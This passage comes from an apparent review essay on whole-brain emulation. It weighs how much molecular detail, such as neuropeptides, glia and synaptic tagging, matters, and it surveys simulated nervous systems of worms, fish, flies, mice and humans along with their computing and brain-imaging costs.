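Peptides activate receptors at a rate set by k_on, and the receptors switch off at a rate set by k_off. The channel's normal conductance is g₀, and m sets how much active receptors change it and in which direction. If m is 0.5 and half the receptors are active, conductance rises 25 percent above g₀.

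In a real neuron, several chemical reactions link the receptor to the channel. OpenWorm considered modelling them all, which would add about 200,000 variables, but rejected the idea for now because most of the reaction rates are unknown. Even the simpler version starts with the same binding rates for every peptide and receptor, though the real rates differ by orders of magnitude. The map shows only which signals are possible, so researchers have to measure the responses of the worm's neurons to find out which signals affect them.

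### Comparing the worm's wiring with its signals

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons in a worm's head. They used light to activate one neuron every 30 seconds and watched for changes in calcium, a sign of activity, in the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or about 6 percent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

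The team compared these results with a model based on the wiring diagram, which used gene expression to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Its predictions of how strongly neurons would respond were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The predictions were still poor after the team adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit the data.

Some of the missing signals were chemical. The team repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. The wiring model fitted these worms better than normal worms, though still poorly. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal passed between the two in normal worms but not in the mutants. Randi and colleagues think 53 is probably an underestimate. They also found peptide signals that acted in less than a second, about as fast as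 many synaptic signals.

The same laboratory then got much better predictions from a model that still included only the worm's known synapses, although the earlier result had seemed to count against building an emulation from a connectome. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of its neighbours' recent activity, plus noise. The researchers fitted the weights to recordings from some worms and tested the model on others. It predicted the responses 92 percent as well as their reproducibility allowed. A model with scrambled wiring did much worse, and adding connections beyond the known synapses did not help.

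Andrew Leifer, who led both studies, said in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that "most signaling is happening along the wires". His colleague Matthew Creamer added that wireless signals could still be very important for particular pairs of neurons, and that differences between worms might hide some of these signals. Isabel Beets, who co-led the peptide mapping, told The Transmitter that it was no longer accurate to see peptides as just helping synapses work.

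The 92 percent figure supports neuron-level models, but it doesn't show that peptides are unimportant. The wiring diagram determines which weights can be non-zero, but their sizes were fitted to normal worms, so the model may reproduce some of the peptides' effects through other neurons. The worms were also immobilised, so the recordings couldn't show whether the model would make a worm turn properly, which is the behaviour that removing tyramine most obviously impairs.

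Researchers also cannot easily work out the worm's signalling from its wiring without running a model. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) found that neurons that cluster together in the wiring mostly do not cluster together in the measured signals. The main exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Only one pair of neurons belonged to the most highly connected group in both networks.

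### Glia and electric fields

Glia can influence behaviour over many seconds. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming stopped moving them forward. After repeated failures, the fish gave up for a while. Each failed attempt activated neurons that release noradrenaline, and calcium built up in glia called radial astrocytes. Disabling these glia made the fish less likely to give up, and activating them made the fish stop swimming. A model could represent this with a number that rises after each failure, slowly falls, and stops the swimming when it gets high enough.

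Glia also affect learning. In 2010 Christian Henneberger, Dmitri Rusakov and colleagues held the calcium level constant inside a single astrocyte in a slice of rat hippocampus. Nearby synapses no longer strengthened after a stimulus that normally strengthens them. Adding D-serine, a molecule that helps activate NMDA receptors, restored the strengthening. A model of this would need the local level of D-serine and a rule for how it changes. Researchers are still working out how much the faster, smaller calcium signals in an astrocyte's finest branches matter. Modeling those signals would require more detail.

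Neurons can influence one another without chemical signals. The currents through their membranes create weak electric fields, which slightly change the voltages of neighbouring cells almost instantly. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found that these fields could shift the timing of a rat neuron's spikes even when they changed its voltage by less than half a millivolt. Chia-Chu Chiang, Dominique Durand and colleagues reported in 2019 that a slow wave of activity could cross a complete cut through a slice of mouse hippocampus, as long as the two sides stayed close together. It is less clear how much these fields matter in an intact brain. A model could include them without simulating molecules, because it can calculate the fields from currents it already tracks.

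### The chemistry of learning

When a synapse strengthens, calcium enters the receiving cell and activates enzymes, which help add receptors within minutes. To make the change last, the neuron usually must also make new proteins. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if given to an animal during training or soon afterwards, but don't affect recall if given six or more days later.

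These proteins can allow activity at one synapse to affect how long another stays strengthened. In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris weakly stimulated one group of synapses in slices of rat hippocampus, which normally strengthens them for only a few hours. The strengthening lasted longer if the researchers had recently stimulated other synapses on the same neurons strongly. They proposed that weak stimulation leaves a temporary chemical tag on a synapse, which captures proteins that the neuron makes in response to the strong stimulation.

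Something similar happens in whole animals. In 2007 Diego Moncada and Haydée Viola gave rats a weak foot shock when they stepped off a platform. The rats soon forgot the lesson unless they also explored an unfamiliar arena within about an hour of the shock. Exploring did not help if the rats received a drug that blocked protein production.

An emulation without the chemistry of synaptic tagging might remember the wrong things the next day, but a model of tagging doesn't have to follow each protein. It can give every synapse a tag that fades over an hour or two, give every neuron a protein level, and make a change in a synapse's strength permanent when the tag and the protein level are both high enough.

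### Why slow chemistry is usually cheap

If a concentration takes ten seconds to change noticeably, the program might need to update it only once per second, a thousandth as often as a voltage that it updates every millisecond.

The table gives rough estimates for adding some of these processes to a model of a human brain with 10^15 synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range.

| Process | Values | Updates per second | Operations per update | FLOP/s |
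|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random release | 10^15 | 1 | 10 | 10^16 |
| Neuropeptide receptors | 10^13 | 10 | 10 | 10^15 |
| Calcium in glia | 10^13 | 10 | 10 | 10^15 |
| Electric fields | 10^10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Synaptic tags | 10^15 | 0.1 | 10 | 10^15 |

The peptide estimate assumes about 100 interactions per neuron, as in the worm. The glia estimate assumes 100 regions per cell, and the electric field estimate divides the brain into cubes 50 micrometres wide. Together, the additions total about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for electrical signalling. Even the full set of receptor reactions that OpenWorm rejected would add only about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, if the human brain had as many per neuron as the worm and each needed ten updates per second.

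These savings shrink when a slow change depends on fast events. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found that a synapse between cultured rat neurons strengthened if the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakened if it fired just after. The change can last for hours, but a model has to get the timing right to within a few milliseconds. Simple learning rules need only a few operations per spike to do this. If learning depends on the detailed rise and fall of calcium at every synapse, updating the calcium levels each millisecond could take the 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s estimated earlier.

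Modellers can also be wrong about which processes are slow. In OpenWorm's proposal, peptides take effect over seconds and clear over 10 to 100 seconds, so the model would miss the sub-second signals that Randi and colleagues measured. Updating the peptides ten times as often would still be feasible. Many separate chemical compartments in each synapse would be a harder problem. With 100 values per synapse, ten updates per second and ten operations per update, the total would reach 10^19 FLOP/s.

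Small errors in slow processes can also build up. If a model weakened every synapse by an extra 0.1 percent a day, the synapses would lose about 31 percent of their strength in a year. Real neurons correct some of this drift by adjusting their synapses to keep their average firing rate steady. A long-running emulation would need similar feedback that settles at the right rate.

### How much variation a brain tolerates

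In an experiment Houweling and Brecht published in 2008, rats learned to lick for a reward when they felt an electrical stimulus in the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. The researchers then made a single neuron there fire a short burst of extra spikes, and the rats licked slightly more often than on trials with no stimulation.

Since one channel can occasionally trigger a spike, a chance molecular event could tip a close decision. But under Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, an emulation doesn't need to reproduce each such accident. If a rat licks on 25 percent of trials without stimulation and 30 percent with it, an accurate model should lick about as often in each case, but need not do so on the same trials. Sandberg argued in 2013 that a brain whose functioning depended on microscopic details would behave erratically. This is a good argument against reliance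 on random fluctuations, but a weaker one against reliance on stable molecular properties, such as the number of receptors at a synapse, because these could differ from person to person without making anyone erratic.

Studies of crabs and lobsters suggest that many of these properties don't need exact values either. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls stomach movements, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals, including some whose settings were very different from one another. Later measurements of crab neurons showed that the amounts of particular channels in the same identified cell can differ severalfold between healthy animals.

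The settings still matter, because about 98 percent of the simulated circuits failed. Even the average of several working circuits may not work. Suppose a cell works only when the product of two channel densities is 4. Densities of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1, but their average, 2.5 and 2.5, gives 6.25. In 2002, Jorge Golowasch and colleagues averaged the settings of many model neurons that fired one spike per burst, and the resulting model fired three. Seung's plan to use one model for every neuron of a type would therefore need a combination of settings that works, which an average may not provide.

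Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can also differ under stress. Marder's group found that the stomach rhythm in crabs stayed well organised over a wide range of temperatures, but broke down in different ways in different animals when warmed further. Marder also told Carlsmith that the circuit's mechanisms help it move smoothly between modes of operation, and that most models can't reproduce these transitions. A model tested only on the normal rhythm could get both the breakdown and the transitions wrong.

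Mammalian neurons tolerate some damage too. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers cut whole dendritic branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses. The neurons still responded best to lines at nearly the same angles as before. But recognising a line's angle is a basic function, and losing those synapses might have harmed a particular memory more.

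### Where memories are stored

Surgeons sometimes cool a patient to below 20°C and stop the circulation while they repair a major artery. The brain's electrical activity stops, often for about half an hour, but most patients wake up with their long-term memories intact. These memories therefore don't depend on continuous electrical activity, so an emulation could start from the brain's stored structure without knowing which neurons were firing.

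Deep cooling mostly slows the chemistry and leaves the molecules in place, so it does not show which structures matter. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that in mature hippocampal neurons, dendritic spines disappear in the cold and return in the same places when the cells warm up. If so, something other than the visible spine must record its location.

The cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel has long argued that the brain stores information inside neurons. After wandering in search of food, an ant can walk almost straight home, so it must keep track of distances and directions and use them in calculations. Gallistel thinks synapses are a poor place to store such numbers, because a synapse's strength can combine the effects of many experiences without recording which ones. Inside a cell, however, a molecule similar to RNA could store a number as a sequence. With four possible letters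 in each position, a ten-letter sequence could take more than a million values.

The best experimental support for Gallistel's view comes from the cerebellum. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues trained individual neurons called Purkinje cells in ferrets by repeatedly pairing two signals separated by a fixed delay. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the right time after the first signal. The researchers stimulated the incoming fibres directly to rule out a timing pattern created elsewhere, so the cell itself seemed to have learned the delay. In 2018 David Glanzman's group took RNA from sea slugs that had become more sensitive after electric shocks and injected it into untrained slugs, which became more sensitive too. This is weaker support, because the RNA might have changed how strongly the neurons respond without carrying any specific memory.

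The evidence for synapses is broader. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues gave mice a light-sensitive protein that collected in spines that had recently grown. After the mice learned to balance on a turning rod, the researchers used light to shrink those spines, and the mice lost much of the skill. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different task did not have this effect. Artificial neural networks have also learned to track a moving animal's position by changing only their connection strengths, so connection strengths can support the kind of calculation an ant needs.

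Another experiment from 2015 complicates the usual account. Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues gave mice a drug that blocks protein production just after the mice had learned to fear a chamber. The mice seemed to forget, and the neurons involved in the memory lost their strengthened synapses. But when the researchers activated those neurons with light, the mice froze in fear. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the pattern of connections had preserved the memory even without the strengthened synapses. Someone who agrees with Gallistel could say instead that the cells themselves had preserved it.

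If Gallistel is right, copying an individual's memories would be much harder, but running the emulation would take little extra computation, because a program could store the number a molecule represents without simulating the molecule. Even a kilobyte for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would total only 86 terabytes, which is probably less than storing the synaptic strengths would take.

Neuroscientists mostly favour the synaptic account, but not confidently. The 312 respondents to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey were 33 memory specialists and 279 people from a computational neuroscience conference. Besides the questions about emulation from a preserved brain, which had median answers of 40 and 62 percent, they were asked how likely such a brain would be to retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 percent, but answers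 clustered around 10 and 75 percent. The specialists' median was 30 percent and the conference group's was 50 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers write that neuroscientists agree that synapses are crucial, but not on which feature of them is the equivalent of a codon, the three-letter unit of the genetic code.

### Testing one circuit at several levels of detail

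Researchers could test how much molecular detail matters by extending the comparisons that Linssen and Koene propose. They could model one circuit at several levels of detail, from spiking neurons down to individual molecules wherever there are too few for an average to be accurate. They could then fit each model to recordings from one group of animals and test it on recordings from another.

Researchers would need to refit each model after removing a detail, because the remaining parts might compensate for it. Testing on new animals matters because a detailed model has more adjustable settings and can fit chance features of the original recordings. The tests should also include conditions absent from the data used to fit the models, such as a drug, a change of temperature or the loss of a neuron.

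OpenWorm plans part of such a test for neuropeptides. A simulation with peptides should match Randi and colleagues' normal worms better than one without them, and the simulation without peptides should match the mutants better than it matches the normal worms. OpenWorm also wants the difference between its two simulations to have a correlation above 0.3 with the difference between the two kinds of worm. This is a low threshold, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation. The mutants grew up without normal peptide release, so their nervous systems may also differ in other ways.

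Noisy measurements can also make a simple model look sufficient, as the worm model that reached 92 percent illustrates. If the responses in one group of worms had a correlation of 0.5 with those in another, a model that did 92 percent as well would have a correlation of 0.46. That would leave little room for a more detailed model to do better, even if the extra details were real. More recordings from each worm would make the test harder to pass.

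The choice of behaviour matters at least as much, because most recordings last minutes or hours, while synaptic tags, new proteins and changes in ion channels may take days to show their effects. Researchers could train zebrafish or mice, give the models the same experience, and test how well the models predict what the animals remember a week later. They could then block protein production in some of the animals and remove it from the models that include it. If a model with one tag per synapse predicted both groups' memory as well as a model with thousands of molecules, there would be little reason to simulate the molecules for that kind of memory.

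## What simulated nervous systems have shown so far

Researchers have simulated all or part of the nervous systems of worms, fish, flies, mice and people. Hardly any of these models simulate molecules, so they are evidence of how much a model of neurons and wiring can reproduce without molecular detail. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models on ten aspects of realism and found that some aspects were missing from every model.

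### The worm

A team led by John White and Sydney Brenner published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. It shows the chemical synapses and about 600 gap junctions, which are channels that connect two cells electrically. Forty years later, nobody has a simulated worm that behaves much like a real one.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but a simulation also needs the strength of each connection, whether it excites or inhibits, and how the receiving cell will respond. To measure those things directly, researchers have to dissect and immobilise a worm and record from one or a few cells with electrodes. They have studied only some of the worm's ion channels this way, so modellers often borrow values from other species. White's team also pieced the diagram together from several worms, and later maps showed that 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can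 differ between two worms of the same age.

Recordings of activity can fill some of these gaps, but a crawling worm bends so much that it is hard to keep track of which neuron is which. In 2023 Adam Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms, though they sampled the activity less than twice a second.

The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, connects model neurons to a simulated worm body. The body can crawl, but in the version the project described in 2018, signals travelled only from the neurons to the muscles. The worm could not sense what its body was doing, follow a smell or learn.

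BAAIWorm, a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, sends signals in both directions between a simulated nervous system and body. The team divided its 136 neurons into compartments less than two micrometres long and included 14 types of ion channel. The body has 96 muscles and zigzags towards food much like real worms. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrode recordings and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.

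The BAAIWorm team then adjusted the model's synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings from real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076) on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a perfect match would not have been a prediction, because the team had fitted the model to these correlations. The zigzagging is more impressive, but it is only one behaviour, and the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and all of its neuropeptides.

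Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the worms' wiring. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting two minutes ahead would take an estimated 30 times as much data, from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would simulate the worm rather than emulate it, because nothing in them has to correspond to the connections in a worm.

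### The zebrafish

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record most of the brain's roughly 100,000 neurons at once, though usually no more than a few times a second. As of Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report, nobody had finished checking a connectome of the whole brain.

Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in part of one fish's brainstem, including a circuit that holds the eyes in place between movements. In their very simple model, each neuron has only a firing rate, and the number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. The model correctly predicted how strongly the neurons in each group tend to respond to eye position, as measured in recordings from 20 other fish. Because the connection strengths came from anatomy, this is good evidence for the neuron-level view, although holding the eyes still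 is a simple task.

Another model, simZFish by Liu and colleagues (2024), has a seven-segment body and two cameras for eyes. The team based the model's small network on recordings of neurons and behaviour, with each unit representing a group of neurons. Real fish use the apparent movement of their surroundings to avoid drifting with the current. The simulated fish did too, as did a robot with the same controller, using only its cameras. However, a few dozen lines of ordinary code could probably also hold a robot in place, so this success does not show that the network works like a fish's brain.

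### Predicting a fly from its wiring

The FlyWire project's map of a female fruit fly's brain contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned about 127,400 of those neurons into a simulation using very little other information. Every neuron in it is the same integrate-and-fire model, with a voltage that leaks back towards its resting level between inputs. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is:

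strength = ± W × number of synapses

The sign depends on which neurotransmitter the sending neuron probably releases, as predicted by other researchers using machine learning. W is the same for the whole brain and is the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

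The model has no gap junctions, no learning and no body, and its neurons stay silent unless something stimulates them. It treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters, although in a real fly they also change how whole circuits respond.

Shiu and colleagues then activated other taste neurons in the model, as well as the touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that make a fly groom itself. They also silenced neurons in the model to see which ones each response needed. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with the behaviour of flies in which researchers had activated or silenced the same neurons. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct.

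The 91 percent figure mainly covers predictions about two circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae, rather than everything a fly does, and the team had used the feeding circuit to set W. The figure also needs a baseline, because if only one in ten types of neuron affected feeding, a model that always predicted "no effect" would be right 90 percent of the time. Stronger evidence comes from the model's new prediction that taste neurons called Ir94e inhibit feeding, which experiments supported. In a companion study, Sapkal and colleagues used the model to help find different circuits that make a walking fly stop in different situations.

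Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. This part of the brain consists of many similar columns, so they combined detailed maps of small regions and repeated the pattern across 721 columns. They did not know how strong the synapses were or how quickly each neuron responds, so they gave every neuron of a given type the same values and adjusted these until the network could detect movement in clips from an animated film.

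The team had not fitted the model to recordings of neurons, yet its T4 and T5 cells came to prefer particular directions of motion, as they do in real flies. The model depended heavily on correct wiring and on whether each connection was correctly marked as excitatory or inhibitory. The result supports Seung's idea of using one model for each type of neuron, at least in a visual system whose wiring varies little from fly to fly. It also shows that researchers can work out some missing values if they know what a circuit is for. They know that this circuit detects motion, but nobody could write down a similar training goal for a whole human brain.

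### A brain model in a virtual body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Its video shows the brain model steering a virtual body. Shiu, who also co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' report, owns shares in the company.

Eon Systems says its virtual fly combines three existing models. The company feeds the visual system activity predicted by Lappalainen's network into a spiking model based on the FlyWire map. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape taken from X-ray scans of a real fly. A post on Human Progress says that the brain's own circuit dynamics produce several distinct behaviours, and that the earlier model predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That figure is higher than the 91 percent in Zanichelli and colleagues' report, and the wording makes the result sound much broader than it was.

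The FlyWire map covers the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, which contains the neurons that move the legs. Something other than the mapped wiring therefore had to turn the brain's commands into steps. A video cannot show how much of the walking comes from the fly's wiring, because virtual flies can walk well without any of that wiring. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary artificial neural networks to control a virtual fly, which learned to walk, fly and make rapid turns like those of real flies.

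The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes another team's preprint, released two weeks after Eon's announcement, in which a network based on a worm's connectome controlled a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, so a worm's wiring cannot contain instructions for walking. Those instructions must have come from the training that connected the network to the body. This doesn't prove that the same is true of Eon's fly, but researchers who credit a connectome with a behaviour should repeat the demonstration with a wrong or scrambled connectome and show that it works less well.

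### Flies that play video games

A newer map, made by researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, Google and two institutions in Cambridge, does include the nerve cord. It covers the entire central nervous system of a male fly, with about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. The researchers had released a proofread version by September 2025 and released the finished data in June 2026. The paper came out in *Cell* that September, and within days programmers were using the map to play video games.

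TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes how Alex Wormuth connected the map to the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons in the model, and a program translates the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which is meant to teach the model to avoid damage. Jessica Paquette tried something similar with Super Mario 64, and in an early clip Mario kept flying into a wall.

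Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* why these simulated flies are not uploads. The wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the current each synapse passes, its delay, or the cells' electrical properties. Programmers have to guess these values, borrow them from other studies, or fit them. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find also did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. In Beat Saber, players slash at blocks in time with music. The fly version's developer said that it had overtrained on one track, did not work on others, and made little use of what the fly saw.

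Other projects trained a flexible program to interpret the fly's activity, or used training to change the connections themselves. Mineault points out that the connectome is irrelevant in both cases, because the training could probably have succeeded with some other large network.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's project, does have a full loop from sensing to movement and back. A webcam provides the fly's vision, and its simulated motor neurons drive a small walking machine. Sensors on the machine then stimulate the neurons that a fly uses for balance and for sensing the position of its legs. But the program reduces all the activity of the leg neurons to two speeds, one for each side of the machine, and mechanical linkages produce the steps. A real fly's nervous system has to coordinate six legs with several joints each.

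Researchers have started running the kind of control experiment that the worm-brained fly calls for. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an October preprint in which a network with the male fly's wiring did better on two artificial cognitive tasks than rewired networks in which each neuron kept the same number of connections. This suggests that the pattern of connections is useful in itself. Another study found no consistent advantage for real wiring on a hashing task, which assigns each item a short code. Neither study tested whether the network behaves like a fly.

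### Mice, rats and people

Scientists began trying to simulate mammalian brains long before anyone had a complete wiring diagram of even a fly's brain. In a 2009 TED talk, Henry Markram promised to simulate a human brain within ten years, according to *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, a Scientific American article by the director of a documentary about his Blue Brain project. The European Union later awarded a billion euros to a larger effort, the Human Brain Project. Within about a year, more than 800 neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising its scientific vision and Markram's leadership. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

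Blue Brain produced very detailed models of rat cortex. The largest recent one covers 36 cubic millimetres, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team placed neurons according to measured densities and connected those whose branches came close together. They then removed connections until the number of synapses was realistic. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living cortex. The team also used the model to recreate five laboratory experiments, two of which had helped them calibrate it.

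The simulated stomach circuits of crabs and lobsters showed that very different settings can produce similar activity, so a model that matches recorded activity may still have the wrong settings. Seung asked the documentary's director how anyone would know if the activity on Blue Brain's screens was wrong. One way to find out is to check a model against several kinds of measurement. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They compared its firing rates and its preferences for lines at different angles with recordings from mice. A later study found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of currents flowing into and out of the cells at different depths. Changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas improved the match, without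 any extra molecular detail.

In 2025 Tadashi Yamazaki, Anton Arkhipov and their colleagues simulated an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had about 9 million neurons, each divided into compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Each simulated second took about 32 seconds. The largest piece of mouse cortex that anyone had mapped synapse by synapse was one cubic millimetre, so the team had to estimate most of the wiring statistically. The simulation showed that a computer can run a model of this size and detail, but not that the model would behave like a mouse's cortex.

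The largest simulations use much simpler neurons. In 2021 Yamazaki's group reported a simulation of a human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. They tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The simulated Purkinje cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range measured in various animals.

Lu and colleagues built a model of the whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. They used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small block of tissue contains and how likely the blocks are to connect. They then adjusted the model to match fMRI scans of blood flow in the brains of people looking at pictures. The simulated scans had a correlation above 0.98 with the real ones in the regions that received input, and 0.75 across the whole cortex.

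These correlations are much less impressive than they sound. The team had fitted the model to scans of this kind. Each point in a scan also averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so an enormous number of different firing patterns could produce the same scan. When the team trained the model to predict how people would rate the emotional content of the pictures, its predictions correlated at 0.655 with the real ratings. That is a decent score, but a program that doesn't resemble a brain could also get it.

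### Why memory and communication limit large runs

| Model | Neurons | Connections | Hardware | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male fly (2026) | 166,700 | 25.6 million linked pairs | 1 consumer graphics chip | 0.7 seconds |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion synapses | Fugaku | 32 seconds |
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion synapses | 82,944 processors of the K computer | 578 seconds |
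| Human brain (Lu) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion synapses | 14,012 graphics chips | 65–119 seconds |

The fly in the table is the one from *Fly Rig Anatomy*. All its data fit on one chip, and it runs faster than a real fly's nervous system. Larger models are slow mainly because computers have to store and move so much data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, which must hold the state of its synapses as well as its own. For the whole brain, that comes to:

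70 million neurons × 15 to 30 kilobytes = about 1 to 2 terabytes

Storing the one to two terabytes of data takes four to eight Blackwell Ultra chips, although one is fast enough for the arithmetic. Reading the data can require far more chips. Many simulators update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, which means reading all the data 10,000 times a second. A Blackwell Ultra can read about 8 terabytes a second, so a simulator that worked this way would need 1,250 to 2,500 chips to run in real time.

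An event-driven program, which reads a synapse's data only when a spike arrives there, avoids most of this. If neurons fire once a second on average, the program reads each synapse about once a second instead of 10,000 times.

A model spread over many chips also has to send spikes between them. A neuron may connect to thousands of others on many different chips, and each chip has to wait for the spikes it needs before it can continue. Lu and colleagues divided up the brain in a way designed to reduce this traffic. Their model still took 65 seconds to simulate one second when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times, presumably because there were more spikes to deliver.

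Better chips have helped less than their arithmetic speeds suggest. Over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and the speed of the links between chips by 1.4. Over ten years, arithmetic becomes about 240 times faster, memory reading 10 times and the links 5 times. If the machine has enough memory, though, slow data transfer affects only how fast an emulation runs.

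### Missing molecules, missing data or missing bodies

The two fly models work without simulating any molecules, but both depend on data about which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Without these data, the modellers would not know which connections excite and which inhibit. Molecular data can therefore be essential even when molecular simulation is unnecessary. Labelling each neuron with its neurotransmitter adds almost no memory or computation.

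The fly models show that wiring and a few such labels can be enough to predict simple responses that take a second or so. They show much less about behaviour that depends on the animal's recent history. A hungry fly and a well-fed one have much the same wiring, but starved flies respond more strongly to sugar and choose cooler places to rest. Shiu's model has nothing to represent hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way every time. Representing hunger might take only a few extra numbers, but testing a reflex in a single state would not show that they were missing.

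It is harder to say why models fail, but missing data seems to explain most of the failures so far. The worm model from Andrew Leifer's laboratory predicted neural responses much better once researchers fitted the strengths of the worm's known synapses to recordings, and the Allen Institute's model improved when researchers changed its connections. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain, so we could learn very little about whether molecular detail matters from a poor match between a simulated mouse brain and a real one.

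Some simulations also fail because they lack a body. A simulated worm that can't sense its own movements will steer badly, however accurate its simulated neurons are. But a missing body cannot explain why wiring-based models made poor predictions about Randi and colleagues' worms, because those worms were immobilised during the recordings.

The worm is still the best evidence that the molecules missing from simulations matter. It steers badly without tyramine, and some signals pass between neurons that no synapse connects. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm had included neuropeptides by 2025, so nobody knew how much including them would help.

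A project on zebrafish may help separate these explanations. In its benchmark, ZAPBench, models use ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish to predict the next 30 seconds. The researchers are also mapping that fish's connectome. If adding the connectome greatly improves the predictions, missing data was a large part of the problem. If it doesn't, the cause could be missing molecular detail or the recordings, which capture about one image a second, too slow to show individual spikes.

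## Whether a brain can be measured well enough to emulate

Researchers may not know what values to give a brain model, even if they have a computer powerful enough to run it. Schons estimates that a fairly simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable values. At 10,000 per neuron, a mouse model would need 700 billion values and a human model nearly 10^15. Modellers can borrow many of these from similar neurons, but the values that make a person's brain different from other people's have to come from that person.

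### From tissue to wiring diagram

To map a brain's wiring, researchers first pump in chemicals that fix the brain's structure in place. The animal dies in the process. They then remove the brain, stain it with heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope.

The images must be sharp because the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers usually aim for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains about 5 × 10^17 voxels. The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams and can average up to 200 million voxels per second, so 20 of them would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes.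 At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost $24 billion to $480 billion.

The human images would also fill at least 2 zettabytes, an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, but software can already compress such images by a factor of 128 without making the neurons harder to trace.

Other software aligns neighbouring images and traces each neuron through them. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two neurons into one. Even rare mistakes matter because, at 20 nanometres per image, a millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images. In some of the best work, about 0.06 percent of neighbouring image pairs are misaligned, which would mean about 30 misalignments in that millimetre. Most might be harmless, but one false merge can give a neuron thousands of connections that belong to another cell.

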